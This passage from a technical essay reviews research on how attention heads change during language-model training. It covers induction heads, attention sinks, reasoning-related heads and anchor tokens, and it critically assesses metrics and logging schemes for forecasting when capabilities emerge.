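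In the global heads, a token's score is the amount of attention it receives from later tokens, usually those 10 to 50 places further on. High-scoring tokens, called anchors, tend to be definitions, intermediate results or points where the model commits to an approach.

Li and colleagues report in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* that preplan and anchor tokens tend to occur together. In 70 problems, about 53% of anchor peaks coincided with a preplan peak or came shortly after one, compared with 37% when they shuffled the positions. The model was also less certain about its next token at preplan peaks. The association is clear, but nearly half of the anchor peaks did not fit the pattern. The paper's 2025 abstract calls the pattern a "mechanism", while the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls it a "regularity". I think "regularity" fits the evidence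 better.

To test whether anchors matter, the researchers replaced a token with another likely one and let the model continue. They compared the content words in the new continuation with those in the original. On a scale where 1 means the same set of words, the overlap averaged 0.53 after they replaced an anchor and 0.63 after they replaced a token with little later attention. Replacing the anchor had the larger effect in 87% of trials.

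The test shows that changing the anchor tokens tends to change the rest of the solution, and Li and colleagues conclude that anchors causally organise the reasoning that follows. But the test altered the text rather than the attention, so it can't show that attention to the anchors was responsible. A word that commits the model to a method would affect what follows no matter how the model kept track of that word.

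In this work, "before" refers to the order of tokens within one solution. A preplan token comes before an anchor, and both come before the answer, but the same copy of the model produces all of them. Qwen3-4B-Base also showed the pattern before the researchers gave it any reasoning training, so finding the pattern in a model is not a sign that such training has worked.

### Giving some tokens more credit

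The markers did turn out to be useful for training. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and training makes successful ones more likely. Their starting point was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to one problem, a program scores the final answers, and each solution gets a credit of

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

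where $r_i$ is the score of solution $i$. If one solution out of four is correct, it gets a credit of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Ordinary GRPO applies the same credit to every token in a solution, whether it is a crucial intermediate result or a filler word. Li and colleagues instead multiplied the positive credit of selected tokens by up to 1.5.

| Tokens that received extra credit | Countdown, 4-billion-parameter model (%) | Average of five maths tests, 8-billion-parameter model (%) |
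|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 39.4 |
| Random tokens | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Tokens the model was unsure about | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| Preplan tokens | 59.9 | 41.3 |
| Anchors | 60.4 | 42.1 |
| Anchors, sharing some credit with preplan tokens | 63.1 | 43.2 |

In the puzzle Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. Giving extra credit to random tokens accounts for about a quarter of the best gain on Countdown, but for very little of the gain in mathematics. Giving extra credit to the 40% of tokens that scored lowest on the attention measures made training worse. The measures therefore identify tokens that are worth reinforcing. But higher accuracy at the end of training doesn't show whether a change in the measures could signal that a model is about to improve.

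### Which heads differ after reasoning training?

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compares models before and after several kinds of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on general text. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written solutions. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model. The paper also covers GRPO. Most of the comparisons use Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

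They looked for heads that affect how a model begins its answer. Each problem came with two openings, one typical of a reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and one typical of the baseline model, such as "To determine the". For every connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$, they estimated how much the difference between the openings affected the model's prediction through that connection:

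$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u-z'_u)\cdot \bar g_v$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ with the two openings. The gradient $\bar g_v$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to the input of $v$, averaged over a gradual change from one opening to the other. The researchers kept the connections with the largest scores and called the result a circuit. A head is "emergent" if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

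Post-training adds no heads, so an emergent head was already in the network. It may have had a small effect before post-training and only just crossed the threshold afterward. The two openings also differ in style, so the method may pick out heads that help the model write like a reasoning model, whether or not they help it reason.

Using problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, Park and colleagues found 56 attention heads in the baseline model's circuit. Distillation added 32 heads and supervised fine-tuning added 34, while GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training problems. About two-thirds of the original 56 heads remained after distillation.

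The researchers also computed circuits every 100 training steps. Under supervised fine-tuning, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. They were mainly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen model, but in the early and middle layers of a small Llama model. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the accuracy of the model's solutions.

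The results for supervised fine-tuning suggest that counting such heads is an unreliable way to forecast capability gains. Many new heads appeared early and persisted, but the model solved fewer problems than before. It often replaced short calculations with long detours. On one AIME problem, it reached the correct answer, 540, then kept checking and went wrong.

Under GRPO, a count of heads that changes at the same time as accuracy also gives no advance warning. In training on GSM8K, scores on harder tests peaked within the first 100 or 200 steps, so checkpoints 100 steps apart are too sparse to show whether the heads or the scores changed first.

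### What happens when researchers remove the heads

To test whether the emergent heads mattered, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero. They also removed heads that appeared only in the baseline's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions. The table gives the percentage of problems that two distilled models solved, on AIME and on AMC, an easier competition:

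| Heads removed | AIME 2024, 1.5 billion parameters | AMC, 1.5 billion | AIME 2024, 7 billion | AMC, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Baseline heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Removing the emergent heads from the smaller model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem. On AMC, removing baseline heads did more harm than removing emergent ones. The larger model did better on AIME without its emergent heads. Park and colleagues suggest that some heads that emerge in post-training aren't important for reasoning, or may even confuse the model. This is reasonable, but it undermines the idea that the method isolates the heads responsible for reasoning.

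Setting a head to zero is also a crude test, because it removes everything the head contributes, including any constant output that later layers rely on. In a small trial, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead. AMC accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50%, whether the heads were emergent or baseline.

Removing the heads that appeared under supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to zero on AIME, and from 56.0% to 0.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. But the scores with the heads intact match those of the model before fine-tuning, so the researchers seem to have removed the heads from that model. If so, the heads were already essential before fine-tuning. This would fit Prakash and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning mainly strengthens mechanisms a model already has. Park and colleagues cite that finding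 as a contrast to their own.

The heads that appeared under GRPO are just as hard to interpret. Park and colleagues took heads from a circuit at step 100 and changed the strength of their outputs in the baseline model. Multiplying the outputs by 1.3 reduced the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%, and so did halving them, but both changes improved the MATH-500 score. These heads clearly affect the answers, but strengthening their outputs doesn't simply improve reasoning.

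The same study also compared Qwen3-8B's performance when it wrote out extended reasoning before answering and when it skipped that step. The model scored 80% on AIME 2024 with the reasoning and 30% without it, but Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only when it reasoned at length. Skipping the reasoning brought many more heads into the circuit, and removing some of them raised the AIME score to 36.6% but lowered the AMC score.

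This is roughly what we would expect from the parity example, since a model that writes less has to do more work per token. It also means that a model's abilities depend on how much it writes. A monitor that only checked which attention heads were present could miss a 50-percentage-point difference between two ways of using the same model.

### Following OLMo 3 through its training

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed a larger model, OLMo 3 7B, through supervised reasoning training. This openly published model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and they concentrated on layers 8–14. In each layer, they recorded vectors at six points in the attention part and five in the feed-forward part, so they measured changes in more than attention. The vectors include queries and keys, but not the attention weights that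 the model computes from them.

Their method comes from research on how brain regions relate to one another:

1. They ran the model on 87 problems from MATH-500, a subset they call MATH-87, and recorded the vectors at all 352 points.
2. They scored how similar each pair of points was, according to how their vectors distinguished the same tokens.
3. They reduced the resulting table to one coordinate per point, so that points with similar relationships to the rest of the model had similar coordinates.
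4. They averaged the coordinates within each layer and measured how far each layer had moved from its position in the base model, the model before reasoning training.

A maturity index then summarises how closely the movement at checkpoint $k$ resembles the movement by the end of training, $K$:

$$m(k)=\frac{\sum_{\ell} s_{\ell,k}\,s_{\ell,K}}{\sum_{\ell} s_{\ell,K}^2}$$

Here $s_{\ell,k}$ is the displacement of layer $\ell$. If two layers have final displacements of 2 and 4, and both are at 1 at an earlier checkpoint, the index at that checkpoint is (2 + 4) / (4 + 16) = 0.3. By definition, the index is 0 for the base model and 1 at the end.

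The index rose from 0.09 after 1,000 training steps to 0.41 after 2,000 and 0.97 after 12,000, and accuracy rose over the same period. Across the seven checkpoints between the base model and the end of training, the correlation between the index and accuracy was 0.97 on MATH-87, 0.91 on AIME 2024 and 0.96 on AIME 2025. Lee and colleagues conclude that the pattern formed during the early rise in performance, but they don't claim that it formed first.

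This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will be correlated. Other groups of seven layers also had high correlations, up to 0.92 on AIME 2025. The index also stopped changing too soon to account for all of the improvement. Between step 12,000 and the end of training, it stayed close to 1 while correct answers rose from 63 to 85 out of 120 on AIME 2024 and from 54 to 70 out of 120 on AIME 2025.

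Nobody could have used this index as a warning during training, because the formula requires the displacement at the end. A developer at step 2,000 would not know that the model was 41% of the way to its final pattern.

### Grafting the layers into the base model

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the layers themselves improved reasoning. They copied all the parameters in layers 8–14 from each checkpoint into the base model, without any further training. On average, the base model solved 34.7 of the 87 problems in MATH-87. The grafts changed its accuracy as follows:

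| Checkpoint that supplied layers 8–14 | Maturity index | Gain on MATH-87 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| Step 2,000 | 0.41 | 7.3 |
| Step 12,000 | 0.97 | 11.5 |
| Step 20,000 | About 1 | 14.6 |
| Step 30,000 | About 1 | 6.9 |
| End of training | 1 | 8.0 |

The grafts show that these layers had learned something useful that could work inside the base model. They don't show that attention was responsible, because each graft also replaced the feed-forward parts. Score changes in individual test runs ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 24.1, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

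Some other layers in OLMo 3 were more useful than layers 8–14. At step 1,000, grafting layers 10–16 raised the base model's score to 40.0 problems out of 87, compared with 35.0 for layers 8–14. At the end of training, layers 22–28 raised it to 44.7, compared with 41.7 for layers 8–14. The evidence for a special region is stronger in the six other sets of finished models that Lee and colleagues tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. In those models, grafts from the layers that their method selected raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, while grafts from layers that didn't overlap with these lowered it.

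On AIME, grafts from every OLMo 3 checkpoint helped, including the one at step 1,000, when the index was only 0.09. The base model got 9 and 6 out of 120 attempts right on the two exams, and the grafts added about 2 to 8 percentage points, so the layers could improve some answers well before their overall pattern resembled its final form. OLMo 3's intermediate checkpoints are public, so researchers could measure its attention weights at the same steps. However, the first checkpoint saved after the base model is at step 1,000, when training had already changed layers 12 and 13.

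## Which measurements can follow these changes during training?

Researchers can track an attention head through training with a simple score if they know which token the head should attend to. Other measures require less advance knowledge, but they respond to many kinds of change, so almost any new ability, or none, could follow a rise. In one model with a billion parameters, one of these measures rose before an induction head formed, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how long before.

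### Scores for copying

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving a model the same random tokens twice. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write out the scores that this test produces. The prefix-matching score is the average weight that a head gives to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. For a sequence of $n$ tokens followed by its repeat:

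$$\text{prefix matching}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $n$ is usually 50. If the random tokens are k, r and m, the input is "k r m k r m". At position 4, the second k, an induction head should attend to position 2, which holds r. A head that gives weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the three correct positions scores 0.8.

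The previous-token score is the average weight on the token just before the current one, in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{previous token}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}A_{i,\,i-1}$$

In the invented example "the old dog", the specialised head gave weights of 0.98 and 0.96 to the preceding tokens, so its average score is 0.97. Early in training, the same head's attention was nearly uniform, but it still scored 0.42 because a three-token text has few tokens to attend to. Uniform attention would score only about 0.04 in a text of 100 tokens, so longer probes better distinguish specialised heads from uniform ones.

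Logit attribution measures what a head adds to the prediction. If $o$ is the head's output at some position, then

$$c=(o\,W_O)\,U$$

gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. $W_O$ maps the head's output into the model's vector at that position, and $U$ is the final matrix that turns such a vector into scores for the next token. Aoyama and colleagues compare the correct token's number with those of the other tokens in the probe. This covers only the head's direct contribution. A previous-token head can be essential for copying and still score poorly, because it works through an induction head in a later layer.

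To test whether the model copies, they recorded its accuracy on the repeated tokens and the average rank of the correct token among all 50,257 candidates. In a 125-million-parameter model, the two head scores and the rank changed abruptly at about the same time, and accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so it doesn't change when the correct token climbs from last place to second. At least part of the delay between the change in attention and the apparent gain in ability therefore came from measuring ability by accuracy.

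### How concentrated is a head?

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight, whichever tokens receive it. At position $i$ it is

$$H_i=-\sum_{j\le i}A_{i,j}\ln A_{i,j}$$

A head that attends uniformly to eight tokens gives each 1/8 of its attention and has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or 2.08. A head that gives one token 0.93 and the other seven 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.39. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 8 for the first head and about 1.5 for the second. The maximum entropy grows with the number of available tokens, so comparisons should use the same positions at every checkpoint.

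Entropy is an unreliable sign of learning because it is low both for a head that finds exactly the right token and for an attention sink.

Selectivity deals with this by naming a target. In Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, it is the weight on the target positions divided by a uniform baseline:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{weight on target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets. The probes have 256 tokens, so with one target this formula could never exceed 255. Yet Xu reports values in the tens of millions for some previous-token heads. The calculation must therefore divide by the average weight that the head actually gave to the other positions, as one table in the paper does explicitly.

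This matters for reading the results, because the ratio then grows very fast near full concentration:

| Weight on the target | Average weight on each of 255 other tokens | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.164 | 0.0033 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 0.0020 | 255 |
| 0.98 | 0.00008 | About 12,500 |

Xu counts a head as an induction head when its selectivity reaches 50. On this reading, a head can qualify with only about a sixth of its attention on the correct token. Storing the attention weight along with the ratio would avoid this problem.

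### How varied are a head's outputs?

The participation ratio looks at what a head outputs instead of where it attends. Xu runs the model on many inputs of the same form, takes the head's output vector at a chosen position in each, and stacks these vectors into a matrix. The singular values of that matrix, $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$, measure how much the outputs extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio is then

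$$\text{PR}=\exp\!\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

This is the exponential of an entropy again, but over directions instead of tokens. If four directions have equal shares, the ratio is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the ratio is about 1.2. A head that produces nearly the same output for every input has a ratio near 1, and a head that retrieves a different word from each input has a higher ratio.

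Xu tested this on a model with 51 million parameters, trained from six seeds on short children's stories. Some training texts contained a secret code that the model had to repeat later. In one run, the ratios for four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 at step 400 to about 22 by step 800. Over the same steps, accuracy on the codes rose from 5% to at least 50%.

Setting these heads' outputs to zero at step 4,000 reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while doing the same to four other heads in that layer had no effect. In the other five runs, the ratio picked out different heads, mostly in the last three layers. Someone monitoring a new run therefore has to measure every head, since an earlier run with the same architecture won't show which ones to watch.

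Xu describes the ratio as finding the heads without task labels. The formula uses no labels, but Xu selected the heads whose ratio changed most between steps 200 and 1,000, the window in which the ability was known to emerge. A high ratio alone isn't a sign of learning, because some first-layer heads in the Pythia models start at about 60, when their attention is still random, and later fall to between 2 and 30.

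To rank heads, Xu therefore adds up the ratio's excess over 1 across training, weighting each interval by the growth in the logarithm of the token count. This favours heads whose outputs stay varied and helps find specialised heads, but a running total is a poor way to detect when something changes.

The measures differ in the advance knowledge they require:

| Measure | Suitable input | What someone has to know beforehand |
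|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | Repeated random tokens | Which position each token should attend to |
| Previous-token score | Any text | That the preceding token may matter |
| Logit attribution | Text with a known continuation | The correct next token |
| Attention entropy | Any text | Nothing about the task |
| Selectivity | Text with a target | The target's position |
| Participation ratio | Many inputs of the same form | Where in the input the head would use the information |

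Gopalani and Hu's attention progress measure is the most demanding, as it requires the complete correct pattern.

### A rise before the induction head

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, applied these measures to three openly published models. Pythia 1B has a billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. OLMo 1B is about the same size but was trained on roughly ten times as much text. OLMoE 1B-7B, trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu planned to measure ten checkpoints of each model at roughly logarithmic spacing, but gives eight for OLMoE when describing the study's limitations.

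At each checkpoint, the model read 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each contained a pair A B and later another A. In Pythia, the head that ended up with the highest induction selectivity developed like this:

| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 21 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
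| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The ratio had risen tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, but selectivity did not cross the threshold of 50 until the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead in training tokens. In all ten heads that made up the final induction circuits of the three models, the ratio rose first, by one or two checkpoints.

The lead could be much smaller than twelvefold, because Xu measured nothing between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. If the head crossed the threshold soon after 1.07 billion, the lead would be only twofold. In a separate check on the same model, the strongest induction selectivity was already 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Xu doesn't identify the head, but Pythia clearly had a strong induction head by then, which supports a smaller lead.

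The timing is even harder to establish for OLMoE because its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, already had at least five induction heads. Without an earlier measurement, it is unclear what changed first in those heads.

The early rise may also have had little to do with copying. At 0.54 billion tokens, the Pythia head gave the correct position less weight than an average position, and its ratio then fell by half before rising again. The head could have had another function that made its outputs varied. Xu finds that the ratio also rises in heads that become attention sinks, two to four checkpoints before they meet the criterion for a sink, and that in previous-token heads it rises together with selectivity. An alarm based on the ratio would go off in all of these cases.

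Xu chose the ten heads from the finished models, so the results don't show how often an early rise in the ratio would be a false alarm. A fair test would take every head whose ratio rises early and count how many later become induction heads. Xu acknowledges that ranking heads by their accumulated ratio doesn't isolate the induction heads in these models, because sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers rank higher.

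Even a perfect record would show only that one property of a head changed before another. Xu compared the ratio with the head's attention pattern but did not determine when copying accuracy rose. That accuracy was low even in the finished models, at 4.1% for Pythia, 1.0% for OLMo and 4.8% for OLMoE.

### Attention sinks can hide the change

Whole-model averages have a further problem, because far more heads become attention sinks than induction heads. Xu classified a head as a sink if attention to the first token was its most selective pattern and that selectivity was at least 30. This is looser than requiring most of the head's weight to be there. The table gives the first measured checkpoint, in billions of tokens, at which each model reached a milestone:

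| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

In OLMo, half the heads had become attention sinks only after 11 times as many training tokens as induction heads took to appear, and in OLMoE after 21 times as many. Xu concludes that these are two separate transitions. In Pythia, sinks had begun to spread by the checkpoint at which induction heads appeared, so separating the two would require more closely spaced checkpoints.

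In OLMo, the share of attention heads that were sinks rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. That is an increase of about 160 of the model's 256 heads, whereas its final induction circuit has only three. If a head's entropy fell from 4 to 1 when it became either a sink or an induction head, forming the three induction heads would lower the model's average entropy by 0.04, and forming the sinks would lower it by 1.9. Someone watching only the average would miss the induction heads and see the new sinks as a major reorganisation.

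The rise in OLMo occurs between two checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's training. Xu calls it a sharp phase transition, but it could have been gradual.

None of the three models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint, and sinks first appeared in or near the middle layers. Averaging entropy over only the first two layers would therefore avoid sinks, but it would also miss nearly all the induction heads. A more general solution is to exclude the weight on the first token and recalculate the entropy from the remaining weights.

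### The heads that copy are not always the same ones

Tracing the finished model's induction heads back through training misses some heads, because the set changes along the way. Xu compared all the heads that passed the threshold when induction first appeared with the final set. The overlap (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

In OLMo, the overlap is low only because more heads joined later. In the other two models, strong early heads also dropped out. The two most selective heads at OLMoE's first checkpoint fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. One of Pythia's final induction heads was absent when the first ones formed. Plotting only the final heads would therefore underestimate the model's early copying machinery and could date its arrival too late.

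Xu then removed the heads that had dropped out, to test whether they had stopped contributing. When induction first appeared, removing them lowered copying accuracy by about 10 percentage points in both Pythia and OLMoE. At the end of training, removing them from Pythia made no difference, because they had become attention sinks. Removing them from OLMoE still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

The two strongest of those OLMoE heads had switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token. This can be the first step in copying, as in the alternative circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. Another OLMoE head had done this throughout and never passed the induction test, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. A monitor that scores only the final copying step would miss such heads.

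The specific heads probably vary between runs, and each of these models was trained only once. But the turnover appeared in all three models, and the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu changed the threshold.

### Measures that don't require a named circuit

Researchers may not know which tokens the heads should attend to for a new ability. Two research groups have developed measures that detect changes without this knowledge, but have tested them only on small models.

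Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how precisely training has fixed a head's parameters. The idea is to ask how much one could change them before the loss rose noticeably. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the current loss. The local learning coefficient is

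$$\lambda=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

If the loss forms an ordinary bowl over two parameters, halving $\varepsilon$ halves the area, and $\lambda$ is 1. If one of the parameters has no effect on the loss, the area shrinks by a factor of only $\sqrt2$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. A lower $\lambda$ means more of the parameters can vary with little effect on the loss. The refined version varies only one head's parameters, or calculates the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code.

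Nobody can compute the volume directly for a language model, so the researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling:

1. They start from a checkpoint and hold everything except one head fixed.
2. They move that head's parameters in many small, noisy steps that favour low loss, with a pull back towards the starting point.
3. They subtract the starting loss from the average loss along the way and multiply the difference by a scaling constant.

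With a constant of 1,000, for instance, a starting loss of 3.200 and an average of 3.212 would give an estimate of 12.

In a two-layer attention-only model, all the heads had similar curves early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shape of their curves alone, and the groups matched the types they had identified separately, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. The induction heads ended with lower values than most of the heads that had memorised common word sequences, which fits the idea that a simple rule takes less information to specify.

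The measure also led them to a mechanism they had not been looking for. Partway through training, the first layer's heads seemed to lose information about simple word sequences. Further tests showed that some of these heads had begun to support a second-layer head that matches nested brackets and quotation marks.

This measurement has not yet been used to make a forecast. The researchers grouped the heads using complete training curves, then confirmed what the heads did. The estimate also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. The researchers trust the order of the values across heads more than the values themselves.

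Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for jumps in the loss instead. Their starting point is that many abilities may arrive suddenly at different times and still add up to a smooth average. Their method, POLCA, separates these contributions by token and by direction of movement in parameter space. For one token $x$ and direction $b$, the change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints is approximately

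$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes along $b$, and the second is how far the parameters moved that way. A slope of −2 and a movement of 0.1 account for a fall of 0.2 in the loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions in which the loss curves most sharply, add up each token's changes over time, and group tokens whose losses fall together.

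One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not the cases that required carrying a 1. In the best group from those curves, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. More than a third of the POLCA groups also had a jump after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of tokens that shared a grammatical construction.

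If attention heads change while the average loss is smooth, that doesn't show they changed before the model improved, because the loss may already have dropped on the few tokens that need those heads. Showing that attention changed first requires measuring the loss on those tokens.

POLCA would be hard to use as a live warning system because it takes its directions from checkpoints throughout the run and discards directions along which the loss has risen by the end. Finding the directions also takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expect the need for frequent checkpoints to be a problem for larger models. Random directions take much less computation and still produced a group with 90% carries, but only 3% of their groups had a late jump.

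### A practical logging scheme

A developer could avoid most of the problems in these studies by recording measurements during training instead of reconstructing them from whichever checkpoints were kept. The records need little storage. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, six numbers for each of the 384 heads take up about 9 kilobytes per measurement, while the model's parameters take up more than a gigabyte.

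For every head, the log should include the prefix-matching and previous-token scores, the weight on earlier copies of the current token, the weight on the first token, the entropy and the participation ratio. Raw weights are better than yes-or-no classifications because researchers can then test a different threshold later. The log should also include the model's loss, mean rank and accuracy on the tokens that need the ability, measured at the same training steps. Logit attribution can be added for abilities with a known correct token.

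The interval between measurements has to be much shorter than the lead someone hopes to detect. One workable rule is to measure whenever the training token count has grown by 2%, but at least every 200 million tokens. That gives a measurement every 50 million tokens around the point where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, and about 1,700 measurements over Pythia's 300 billion tokens. Running the model on 2,000 probes of 256 tokens at each measurement would add roughly 0.1% to the training compute. Early measurements need 32-bit arithmetic, because Xu found that some of Pythia's initial attention weights were too small for the 16-bit format.

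The developer should fix the probe inputs before training and keep them out of the training data. Repeated random tokens and ordinary text with a recurring phrase can test copying. The developer should test each ability with several prompts and at several positions. When Xu classified heads in a 124-million-parameter model at five positions instead of one, about a fifth of the previous-token labels changed. For two-hop questions, the probes could include shuffled facts and distracting chains, and the developer could log the attention weight from the last token to the bridge and to the answer. For written reasoning, researchers have not agreed on an attention pattern worth scoring separately.

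The following controls would make the record much easier to interpret:

- **Random targets.** Computing selectivity for randomly chosen positions shows how high it gets by chance. In Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile of these values stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1 at five checkpoints, while the maximum ranged from 7 to 768. The percentile is therefore a much steadier basis for a threshold.
- **Broken probes.** Replacing the second A with an unrelated token removes the reason to attend to B. A head that still attends there is responding to something other than the repetition.
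- **Several random removals.** A test that removes suspected heads should also remove equally many random heads from the same layers, more than once. In one such control on Pythia 1B, copying accuracy rose from 4% to 36%, but eight further random choices averaged 8%.
- **Repeated and negative runs.** The log should cover several seeds and some runs in which the ability never appears. Aoyama and colleagues found that models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer didn't form induction heads, which makes such runs a cheap negative control for copying.

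## Can the time of a jump be forecast from an attention signal?

Attention signals have been used to forecast the time of a jump, but only for one simple ability in very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained two-layer transformers on artificial text and used the appearance of a previous-token head to predict when each run would begin to copy repeated sequences. The predictions came about 1,000 training steps ahead, and most were accurate to within 150 steps. But when Howe changed the training text slightly, the same signal falsely predicted copying in every run that could not learn it. Nobody has yet published a comparable forecast for multi-step reasoning.

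Even this limited result conflicts with the essay *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, which says nobody can predict exactly when a capability will appear during a single training run.

### What a forecast has to supply

Howe's complaint about earlier work on warning signals is that researchers never scored them as forecasts. Scoring one requires five things:

1. An event, defined in advance as a fixed level of performance. Howe first used half of each run's highest score, but a single late outlier can shift that point, and nobody knows the highest score until training ends.
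2. An alarm that depends only on measurements made so far. Each run gets one alarm.
3. A lead time, which is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. An alarm after the event scores zero, and an event without an alarm is a miss.
4. An interval for the date, such as "between steps 6,025 and 6,325", and a record of how often such intervals contained the event. If the forecaster claims 90% coverage, about nine new runs out of ten should fall inside.
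5. A false-alarm rate, which is the share of negative runs in which the alarm goes off.

An alarm may be correct on a negative run that would have gained the ability with more training. Howe therefore also created negative runs by removing something the ability depends on, so that it could never form. The last safeguard is a blind test, in which the forecaster fixes every threshold, then trains new runs and scores them once.

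The definition of the event should also cover abilities that fade. Howe found that the best induction head's score in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion training tokens.

A monitor can detect an event well without giving advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for broad misalignment that emerges during further training, which is a different problem from capability jumps. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the event occurred, the alarm came before the event in four, at the same step in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead was zero. A developer could use such a monitor to stop a run promptly, but not to forecast the event.

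### A forecast that ignores the model's internals

An attention signal is only worth measuring if it predicts the time of a jump better than a developer could before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues have a formula for making that earlier prediction from the batch size *B* (the number of passages in each training step) and the context length *C* (the number of tokens in each passage).

They trained GPT-2-style models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, with many combinations of *B* and *C*, and added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with very short contexts never formed induction heads, which left 35 in total. For each one they fitted three straight lines to the curve of the best prefix-matching score, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. The bend between the first two lines is their date for the induction head. A regression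 then gave the number of training tokens at that date:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size raises *N* by about 55%. But each step covers twice as much text, so the head appears after about 23% fewer steps.

Pythia's batches contain 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000, $1{,}024^{0.63}$ is about 79 and $2{,}048^{0.38}$ is about 18. Their product is about 0.82 billion tokens, which Pythia reaches at roughly step 390.

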